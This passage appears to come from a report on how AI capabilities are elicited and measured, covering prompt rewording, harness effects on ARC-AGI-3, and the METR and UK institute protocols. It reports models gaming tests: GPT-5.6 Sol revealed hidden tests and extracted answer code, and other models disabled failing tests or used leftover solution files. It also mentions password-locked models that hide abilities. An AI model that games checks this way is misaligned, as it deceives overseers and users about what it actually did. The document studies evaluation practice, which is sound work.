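Researchers also don't know how far the results apply to the largest models. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and leading companies rarely release the base versions of their reasoning models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. In the models tested so far, reinforcement learning clearly improves performance when the procedure allows one attempt, but it has usually added little, and has sometimes lowered performance, when the procedure allows hundreds of attempts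 and uses a perfect checker.

### Rewording the question instead of repeating it

All these studies repeat the same wording, but users phrase requests differently. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, by Kazem Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland, treats the underlying question as the object of the test and its wordings as samples. The accessibility of question q, written A_q, is the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen equivalent wording correctly. Averaging over questions gives two scores for k wordings:

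Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A_q)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average of A_qᵏ

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all k do. Suppose wording makes no difference to model A from the earlier example, so that A_q is 1 for half the questions and 0 for the rest. Model C has A_q = 0.5 on every question. Both models average 50 percent. With five wordings, A scores 50 percent on both measures, while C scores 97 percent on Access@5 and 3 percent on Reliable@5.

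Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. One language model reworded the questions, and others discarded the rewordings that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with these decisions on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they checked. Most questions ended up with seven to ten wordings.

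For the median model, the outcome depended on the wording for 55 percent of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 37 percent in MMLU. On mathematics and tool use, the figure was 20 to 24 percent. It was 6 percent on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, because the models failed most of those questions under every wording.

Guessing probably accounts for part of the MMLU figure. A model that picks one of four options at random for each of eight wordings of a question will get some right and some wrong about 90 percent of the time. Guessing is a much weaker objection for mathematics, where a lucky answer is unlikely.

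The researchers then compared 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In 53 percent of the pairs, one model was better on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. This is partly expected when the averages are so close. With two wordings, the two scores always add up to twice the average, so if two models have exactly the same average, the one with the higher Access@2 must have the lower Reliable@2. The size of the differences matters more. Both differences exceeded two points in only 11 pairs, but some were large. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, yet Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

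A smaller experiment tested four models on three benchmarks, comparing five wordings of a prompt, each tried once, with five attempts at a single wording. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both effects were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Repeating one prompt therefore tends to understate what a model can achieve and overstate how reliable it is. The studies of reinforcement learning may have the same weakness, since a model that never solved a problem under one prompt might have solved it under another.

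### A number or a distribution

These results favour describing a capability by how success rates vary across questions, not just by their average. To give a single score for five wordings or five attempts, testers have to decide whether one success is enough or all five are necessary. Each score summarises the distribution of accessibility across questions, and testers could work out the whole distribution if they knew Access@k for every k.

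Faghih and colleagues plot the share of questions whose accessibility is at least τ, for every τ between 0 and 1. Setting τ to r, the orthodox definition's reliability threshold, gives the share of questions on which the model is reliable enough. The left end of the curve gives the share it can answer under at least some wording, and the right end gives the share it answers under every wording. A tester who reports the whole curve doesn't have to defend one value of r for every reader.

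It can also reveal changes that an average hides. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of only 3.0 points, even though 25 percent of the questions became more accessible and 32 percent became less so. The share of questions that the models answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

The distribution is still only an estimate because, like Jo and Wilson's average, it depends on a sample of wordings. A model may answer a question correctly under all eight wordings and fail on a ninth, so adding wordings can increase the number of questions with mixed results but never reduce it. Testing two wordings of half the questions takes as many runs as an ordinary benchmark, and on five of the six benchmarks it estimated average accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy.

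People choosing a model or deciding whether to release one still need a single figure, and the right figure depends on how the model will be used. On the tool-use benchmark, Qwen3 1.7B and GPT-5.4-Mini had nearly the same average accessibility. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 6.8 points behind when one was enough. A company whose software acts on every output without checking it would do better with GPT-5.4-Mini. A company that can detect failures and try again would get more from the Qwen model, though it would need about 28 percent more calls for each question the model can answer.

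## How much scores change with the harness and the budget

Wording changed small models' scores by up to 15 points in Jo and Wilson's tests, but the harness can change scores much more, even for the strongest models. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 98.6 percent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

### Games without instructions

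*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents its benchmark as a test of how efficiently a system learns something new. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and a way of selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from books is little help. Later levels combine what the player had to work out in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely.

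The foundation has published 25 of the 135 games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. According to *Schema* (2026), the foundation does not release either of these sets for general academic use, so outside teams usually report results on the public games, while official scores come from the semi-private ones.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a person. If a representative human tester finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

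s = min(1.15, h/a)².

A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model playing a five-level game matches the human on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. The fourth level scores ¼, so the game's score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼)/15, or 47 percent.

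Because of the square, a modest improvement in play can raise the score a lot. A model that needs more actions than the human can triple its score on a level by using 42 percent fewer. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a harness that helps a model think before it moves can raise the score without penalty.

ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. It expects this to make a negligible difference to scores, since such a slow solution would earn only about 4 percent of the credit for that level. But a model stopped on level 2 also can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight.

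### Harnesses built for the benchmark

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 percent. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools because it wanted to compare models with people who arrive at a testing centre having never heard of the games. It also objected that scores obtained with a purpose-built harness would partly measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" the harness.

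In the extreme case, a harness that ARC Prize itself released scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, without needing a language model. A designer who has never seen the individual games can still inflate a score, for example by writing general strategies for games of this type into the prompt or choosing tools that suit them. ARC Prize excludes both kinds of help from its official leaderboard.

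It supports this policy with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

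The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report on the launch, describes the first game, TR87, as known and the second as unfamiliar. But TR87 is not one of the three games that ARC Prize lists as the researchers' targets. If the researchers had not seen it, the harness carried over almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another, though two games are too few to tell how often either happens.

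The result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, as ARC Prize points out, so its zero on TR87 without a harness was a poor guide to what it could achieve. It is less clear how much of the 97.1 percent is due to the model rather than the harness. ARC Prize (2026) compares the Duke harness to a prize-winning competition entry in which a small model plays by writing and running Python. A sceptic could object, as with Lawsen's program for the Tower of Hanoi, that running code changes the task.

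François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has a broader reason for leaving such harnesses out. According to The Decoder, he argues that a generally intelligent system should handle a new task without special help, because ordinary people can. This is a good reason when the goal is to learn how close AI is to human generality, but it doesn't apply when the goal is to learn what an attacker or a company could get Opus 4.6 to do, since they can build whatever harness they like.

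ARC Prize recognises that harnesses have economic value and keeps a separate community leaderboard for them, whose scores it does not normally verify. It also expects commercial models to incorporate the most general ideas from outside harnesses, as it believes OpenAI's o1 did with chain-of-thought prompting. A technique that counts as outside help now may therefore count as part of the model's interface later.

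### What GPT-5.6 Sol could remember

A public dispute over this boundary began in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 percent, while Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). After looking at recordings of its model's play, OpenAI concluded in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that much of the model's trouble came from the harness.

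GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each visible reply, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and discoveries behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which contained the record of the model's early moves.

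ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists carrying lessons from one level to the next among the skills the games require. A harness that deletes the reasoning in which a model drew those lessons makes them harder to carry forward, for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability to learn. People in the testing centre did not have this handicap.

OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction replaced a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the model scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent with these settings, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

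OpenAI measured a harness effect of 25 points, from 13.3 to 38.3. The official score of 7.8 percent comes from different games, so subtracting it from 38.3 exaggerates the effect. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the two scores side by side. Nobody can easily correct for the difference between the sets, because ARC Prize describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones in its paper, but as harder than the semi-private ones in its later testing policy.

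OpenAI concludes that evaluations rarely measure a model alone, because scores also depend on the settings, harness and prompts. It recommends that evaluators use the settings in its own products. This is sensible advice for predicting how those products will perform, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in it, and a rival could ask for its own preferred settings too.

OpenAI's report does not give a separate score for each setting, so it is unclear which mattered more. Testers can find out by adding or removing one part of a harness at a time. Moghe (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, did this on an earlier benchmark in the series. Adding a step that re-explores a puzzle if needed raised success on one attempt by 9.8 points. Removing a thinking tool lowered success within two attempts by 5.75 points.

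Chollet replied to OpenAI that testers should not use harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but may use general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can turn on. He accepted that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. Using one interface for all models had not guaranteed parity either. The Decoder reports a disagreement over whether the official tests ran OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already had.

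Chollet's rule concerns where a setting came from. The test with a copying program instead subtracts what a harness achieves without a capable model, but it gives a similar answer here. A copying program attached to the replay harness would score 100 percent, so none of that score is due to the model. With retained reasoning and compaction, the copying program would have nothing useful to retain and would score close to zero. On this test, the 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained therefore count as the model's own work, which the official harness had been discarding.

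### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize responded by testing with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context-management features of the company that made the model. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form testers cannot read and compacts long conversations.

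ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games from September 2026. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
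| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |

At the maximum setting, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and lowered the cost by about a third. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the harnesses more closely, on 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both. On these, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. More computation therefore can't explain the better scores. A more likely explanation is the one OpenAI gave for the earlier model, which is that the model no longer had to work out the game again before each move.

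The widely reported figure of 99.9 percent is Astra's best score across the effort settings. ARC Prize runs each test once, and the adapter scores in the table are all within 1.5 points of each other, so the difference between 99.9 and 98.6 may be chance. Many reports also compare 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web later corrected its comparison to 62.7 against 7.8, with both scores from the Standard harness. That 55-point difference is more than twice what retained reasoning and compaction added to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games.

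ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and that it will report them separately. The adapter score is the relevant one for a customer who builds on OpenAI's interface. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, although it may still disadvantage a model trained on the assumption that its reasoning would be kept. The Next Web regards the adapter result as the score of an assembled system, not of the model on sale, but adds that any developer can use the same documented features.

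### Thinking longer and spending more

Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased Astra's score by 24 points with the Standard harness but by only 0.2 points with the adapter. According to The Next Web, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Astra mostly needed a better memory of what it had already done, but a tester who varied only the effort, and only with the Standard harness, would have concluded that it needed long reasoning to play these games.

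With the Standard harness, maximum effort also cost $22,000 less than medium effort, because Astra solved the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls. A graph of score against money spent would therefore slope downwards. The rule that a larger budget can never lower the best attainable score still holds, because a budget is a limit that testers set beforehand, whereas these costs are what each run used. A run costs more when the model makes no progress in a game and keeps making calls.

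ARC Prize's policy allows at most $10,000 for a single run on the semi-private games, but every Astra run in the table cost more than that, so a reader who knows only the written policy would misjudge the procedure behind the scores. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, Astra would have had to stop early, and its scores would probably have been lower with both harnesses. The Standard runs would have lost more, since they would have been further from finishing at the cap.

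### When only the marking changes

Scores can also change greatly when the harness and the budget stay the same. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated in many attempts. In one case it put code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

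METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The model, the harness and the attempts are the same in every row. Only T changes in the notation S(M, e, T), because the task includes the rule for marking answers. A reader who saw 11.3 hours in one report and 270 in another might attribute the more than twentyfold difference to a new harness, even though the elicitation was the same.

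Discarding the attempts resembles Harding and Sharadin's protocol, which ignores outputs not directed at the task. Discarding them also leads to the difficulty Harding and Sharadin warned about. After METR removed the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer who needs working software gains nothing from a program that passes by reading the hidden tests, so for that purpose cheating should count as failure. A security team might learn more from the cheating than from the tasks, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is also an ability. But it is a different ability from software work, and including it in the time horizon for software work would make that number harder to interpret.

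Marking and elicitation are not fully independent. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions not to cheat might reduce the number of disputed attempts and bring the three estimates closer together. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

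Something similar happened on a smaller scale with ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37 percent, while Opus 4.6 had 0.25 percent. By April, ARC Prize had switched to a less demanding baseline, the upper-median player, and begun giving some credit for beating it. Opus 4.6 then led with 0.50 percent, and Gemini had 0.40 percent. Unless ARC Prize also reran the models, the scoring changes alone reversed their order.

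### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten on another, so researchers have looked for a common unit for elicitation gains. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the compute used in the original training to get the same improvement.

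Suppose a benchmark score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A technique that adds Δ points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

G = 10^(Δ/b).

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, a technique that adds 14 points has about the same effect as a fivefold increase, and one that adds 26 points has about the same effect as a twentyfold increase. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools and ways of selecting answers. They estimated that most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The AI Security Institute cites a similar range.

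These estimates describe models from 2023 and earlier, and the measure depends heavily on b. If b is 2 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 20, the same 14 points correspond to a ten-millionfold increase, which is too large to test. Scores on some benchmarks do rise that slowly. ARC Prize reports that larger training runs did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and that models without extended reasoning still do poorly on it. On such a test, a large compute-equivalent gain mostly shows that scaling up the older kind of training was a poor way to raise the score.

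A single figure for "the value of elicitation" would also be misleading because the gain depends heavily on the test conditions. In ARC Prize's tests, the same two features added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort. Converting either gain into an equivalent amount of compute would suggest that it was a property of the technique alone.

### Whether the gap can be predicted

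If the elicitation gap followed a simple rule, testers could run one low-effort procedure and add a correction to its score. To do this, they would need to know at least how the gap changes as models improve.

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the gain from keeping reasoning and compacting history grew from 25 to 36 points at maximum effort, but fell from 2.9 to 1.6 as a multiple of the original score. The two models were tested on different games, so the comparison is loose. Within Astra, on the same games, the gap shrank as effort increased, but only because the adapter scores were already close to 100 percent and had little room to rise. The gap can't exceed 100 minus the standard score, so it must close as a model's score with the standard harness approaches 100 percent, even if a better harness might still help on harder tasks.

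The gap can also shrink because the standard harness improves. If ARC Prize adopted the Provider Adapter as its only harness, Astra's gap at maximum effort would fall from 36 points to at most 1.4, with no change in the model. Such drops would recur if, as ARC Prize predicts, good ideas keep moving from outside harnesses into commercial products. A shrinking gap may then mean that developers have adopted the known techniques, and a new technique could widen it again.

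Rankings also change with the harness. Booz Allen (2026), a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, scored 18 American and Chinese models on how far each could get through an attack on a real network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished unaided. Booz Allen then gave an attack harness to the model ranked 15th, and it matched Mythos. Booz Allen concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk and that evaluators should assess the whole system.

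The firm has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who uses such a ranking to decide which models need safeguards. It doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, because Claude Mythos had already completed the attack and the test could not measure what a harness might add to its performance. A longer or better-defended network might separate them again.

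NVIDIA claims that its agent system, AVO, raised Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 percent to 100 percent, which would put it level with Astra and its adapter. On the official Standard harness, Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 30 points. NVIDIA's baseline matches Opus 5's official score, which comes from games that outside teams can't normally use, so the two scores NVIDIA reports may come from different games. Still, if both models can reach about 100 percent with the right harness, the benchmark can no longer show which has the higher best attainable performance.

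There is better evidence that a gain can carry over to new tasks, at least when the technique is general. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, and neither technique contains anything about puzzle games. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and then a different model on games that ARC Prize had withheld. The Duke harness, by contrast, had no effect on BP35.

Even in a general setting, the model may have been trained on material similar to the benchmark. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3, when solving puzzles from an earlier ARC benchmark, used the correct code for each colour without being told it, which suggests that similar puzzles were in its training data. Such training could raise Astra's scores with both harnesses, but it would not readily explain the difference between them, since the weights and the games were the same with both.

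ARC Prize runs selected outside submissions on its semi-private set to catch harnesses that work only on familiar games. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score only if it is within 15 points of the public one. This margin allows for the difference in difficulty between the two sets, but it can also let through a harness that is fairly heavily tailored to the public games. For example, a harness that scored 60 percent on the public games and 46 percent on the unseen ones would pass.

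## What can be concluded when no procedure succeeds

One good harness was enough to show that GPT-6 Astra could win nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's games. If Astra had scored close to zero with both harnesses, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because a third harness might have worked. In general, success under any procedure in the class E proves that the model's reach is at least that high, but even a hundred failures don't prove that every procedure in E would fail.

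The success has to be genuine, though. Models sometimes score well by looking up a benchmark's answers online, disabling the tests they fail or finding a solution file left in the test environment, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Failures can be spurious too, because a hosting company may run a compressed or wrongly configured copy of the model. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises outside evaluators to compare their first results with published scores and investigate any large difference.

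Chance can also hide a success. If a procedure works with probability q on each independent attempt, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible at the usual level of confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 40 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1 percent. A 1 percent rate is enough for an attacker who can make a thousand attempts and recognise a success. These upper limits apply only to the procedure the testers used.

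### How far a failed search lowers the probability

A failed search is strong evidence only if it would probably have succeeded had the ability been there. Someone who glances into a flat and sees no cat has learned little, but someone who has looked under every bed and in every cupboard has learned a lot. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the ability, meaning that some procedure in E would bring it out. Let d be the probability that the search finds the ability if it exists. If the search never reports a false success, the probability after it fails is

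p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose testers think there is a 30 percent chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and their search detects this ability in 80 percent of the models that have it. Out of 100 models like this one, 30 would have the ability, and the search would miss it in 6 of them. The search would also find nothing in the 70 models that lack it. So if the search finds nothing, there is still about an 8 percent chance (6 out of 76) that the model has the ability.

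| Share of existing abilities that the search finds (invented) | Probability after failure, starting from 30% | Probability after failure, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 65% |
| 50% | 18% | 54% |
| 80% | 8% | 32% |
| 95% | 2% | 10% |

A careless search hardly changes the probability that the model has the ability. The table also shows how two people can accept the same test and disagree about the model. One of them may start at 70 percent because a slightly larger model already has the ability. A search that lowers the other person's estimate to 8 percent would lower this one's to 32 percent.

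A second search is more informative the more its methods differ from those of the first. If it also finds 80 percent of abilities, independently of the first, its failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 8 percent to under 2 percent. But its failure adds almost nothing if the second team tries the same prompts and harnesses. The variety of methods therefore matters more than the number of attempts, which is why the failure of several different methods to raise gpt-oss's security scores was good evidence.

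Nobody knows d, but testers can estimate it by running the same search on models known to have a hidden ability, such as password-locked ones, which is how *The Elicitation Game* compares elicitation techniques. If the search succeeds on 16 of 20 such models, the best estimate of d is 80 percent. But with so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent, so the final probability in the example could be anywhere from about 16 percent down to 2 percent. The true d may be lower still if abilities that nobody planted are harder to bring out.

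The scores during a search are another clue to how much more effort could achieve. Suppose three successive doublings of effort add 10, 5 and 2.5 points, taking a model from 20 to 37.5 percent. If the gains keep halving, all later doublings together will add only another 2.5 points, so effort of this kind will never get the model past 40 percent. But a different kind of effort can raise the score further. In experiments with GPT-4, METR (2024) allowed 500,000 tokens a task, by which point its agents' success rates had levelled off. With the same simple harness, the base model succeeded on 5 percent of tasks and a version that OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30 percent, a difference that a flat curve for tokens would not have revealed.

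### METR's protocol

Testers need a practical rule for when they have searched enough. The example protocol that METR (2024) published is for finding out whether a model can carry out substantial harmful tasks without human help. In outline, testers should:

1. Improve the model's performance on a set of development tasks by fine-tuning it, rewording the prompts and changing the harness.
2. Run the improved version on separate test tasks, with a computing budget for each task of at least twice what the human labour would cost.
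3. Read the record of each run that fell short of full marks and work out why, in case the fault lies with the task, the scoring or the harness.
4. Check that the results form a sensible pattern, with more successes on easier tasks.
5. If the 95 percent confidence interval includes the danger threshold, repeat the runs until it doesn't (with a correction for stopping early) or treat the model as above the threshold.
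6. Adjust the score for improvements that people may make later, and compare the adjusted score with the threshold.

The first step is complete when another team could not quickly and predictably do better on the test tasks. METR designed the work for a small team with about a month and less than $2 million, so it is a compromise between cost and the risk of badly underestimating the model.

METR's guidelines on elicitation sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "real" failure reflects a limit of the model. A "spurious" one looks easy to fix with a general improvement to the training or the harness. A third kind needs a fix that suits one task but might make the model worse at others. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviewers judged the main mistakes in 152 failed runs to be real in 68, spurious in 78 and of the third kind in 6. In one spurious failure, the model filled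 a command with blank space, which a better harness could have caught. A tester who looked only at the scores would have counted all 152 failures as evidence of inability.

METR then tried to repair one kind of spurious failure. It chose ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its reasoning supported. The researchers rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the model continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action until they ran out of tokens, which might be another repairable fault.

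The researchers arguably did part of the model's work by choosing which actions to reject. METR's partial answer was that GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised the unsupported step in all 20 cases it was given, so software could do the rejecting. But METR does not report how often GPT-4 Turbo would also have rejected good actions, and a harness that often rejected good actions might lower the score.

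When reviewers sort failures into real and spurious ones, they will overestimate the model if they call a real limit spurious. They will underestimate it if an available improvement doesn't correspond to any particular mistake. For example, a technique that made the model reason slightly better at every step could raise its score a lot, but nobody would have predicted this from reading the failed runs.

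### The UK institute's protocol and held-out tasks

METR's protocol leads up to a decision about a threshold, while the UK AI Security Institute's protocol is designed mainly for experiments that other researchers can reproduce and compare. Under the Institute's protocol, researchers choose a baseline and a specific type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They keep the answers to test tasks out of the tuning material and allow for differences between the tuning tasks and the test tasks. They then fix gross failures, work through the prompting techniques, and report the results in a standard format, including what did not work.

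That record of failed techniques is especially important when the whole search fails, because a reader who doesn't know what the researchers tried can't estimate d, and so can't tell whether the failure means much. Gringras and Salahshoor go further and treat a capability claim without its elicitation conditions as a claim only about a testing configuration. The institute admits that elicitation is partly a craft. It treats the more intuitive parts of its checklist as evolving norms, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how thorough a search was.

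Evaluators can guard against procedures that supply the answers by keeping test answers out of the tuning material. The International Network, which refers evaluators to the institute's protocol, calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the problems into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five problems to see how the model behaves, and a tuning set of 70 to 80 percent of the problems to improve the procedure. They don't look at the evaluation set, the remaining 20 to 30 percent, until tuning is over.

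With 200 problems, the sets might contain 4, 150 and 46. Suppose the model can solve 20 percent of the problems unaided, and that during tuning the testers gradually add worked solutions to 60 of the 150 tuning problems to the prompt. If the model copies those and solves 20 percent of the other 90, its tuning score is 52 percent. It still scores about 20 percent on the 46 unseen problems, which shows that the higher tuning score came from copying. If the worked solutions had taught it a general method, both scores would have risen.

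Held-out tasks don't guard against a harness that does the work itself, since a calculator can add new numbers as easily as old ones. Splitting the tasks also leaves fewer for the final test. If the model fails all 46 evaluation problems, a true success rate of about 6 percent on such problems is still plausible. The unseen problems also usually come from the same benchmark, so they are more similar to the tuning problems than real work is. METR would like to choose development tasks that differ from the test tasks about as much as the test tasks differ from real-world work.

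### Margins for later improvements

Testers can't try a harness that somebody will invent next year. According to METR, if a developer's team fails to elicit much greater capabilities in a month, that is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But METR cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and that general progress with AI agents may later make it easy to achieve gains that are hard now.

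Testers can allow for untried procedures that might score higher by adding a safety margin to the best score they found. In experiments with GPT-4, METR raised success from 30 to 38 percent with its own prompts, tools and method of choosing actions, though the difference could be chance. OpenAI's earlier training of GPT-4 had added 26 points on the same tasks. If a model's best score is 30 percent and the danger threshold is 50 percent, an 8-point margin leaves the model below the threshold, but a 26-point margin takes it to 56 percent.

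The right margin therefore depends on how much of the easy improvement the developer has already made. METR tentatively concluded that a model competently trained as an agent was hard to improve greatly, though METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it did not try several obvious techniques. Later evidence also suggests caution, since retaining reasoning and compacting history added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games, long after agent training had become routine.

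*Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a preliminary write-up by two researchers, expresses expected improvements as compute-equivalent gains, which testers can convert into benchmark points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points on a benchmark, an expected fivefold gain over the coming year calls for a margin of about 14 points. The researchers warn that their write-up contains a lot of guesswork, and the margin is only as reliable as the forecast.

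Testers can also build a margin into the threshold. Beth Barnes of METR helped draft the elicitation method for Anthropic's original policy. She stressed that it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded just 10 percent of the time, with about $1,000 of computing per task. METR's protocol also set a cautious limit, at tasks of one hour. METR thought a model scoring below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The limit doesn't help in assessing today's leading models. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, although it calculated that figure differently.

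A margin has to last longer if the developer releases the weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers elicit the model's capabilities thoroughly before such a release, because they will have no control over the model afterwards.

### Abilities that testers cannot recognise

A thorough search can also fail because the testers don't know what a successful solution looks like. Fine-tuning often depends on human demonstrations, and locked models trained on poor demonstrations performed well below their hidden level. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model may be unable to learn the demonstrated method but able to complete the task by a strategy the evaluators never thought of. A well-resourced state might also have better training data than any evaluator, such as a private database of software flaws.

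Graders create a similar difficulty. Suppose a search would bring out an ability 80 percent of the time, but experts recognise it in only 30 percent of those cases because the model's correct answers look wrong to them. The search then finds only 24 percent of such abilities. If we initially thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model had the ability, a failed search lowers that chance only to 25 percent. The International Network advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgments on a sample of answers. This catches a grader that is worse than the humans, but not a mistake that the humans share. The problem is smaller for programs and formal proofs, which a computer can check.

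Testers may also fail to look for the right ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A red team of testers thinks of ways people or AI systems could cause harm, designs tasks that any such plan would require, and shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning. The argument assumes, among other things, that the red team is about as good as the users and the AI systems at thinking of harmful strategies. That assumption becomes harder to defend as models improve.

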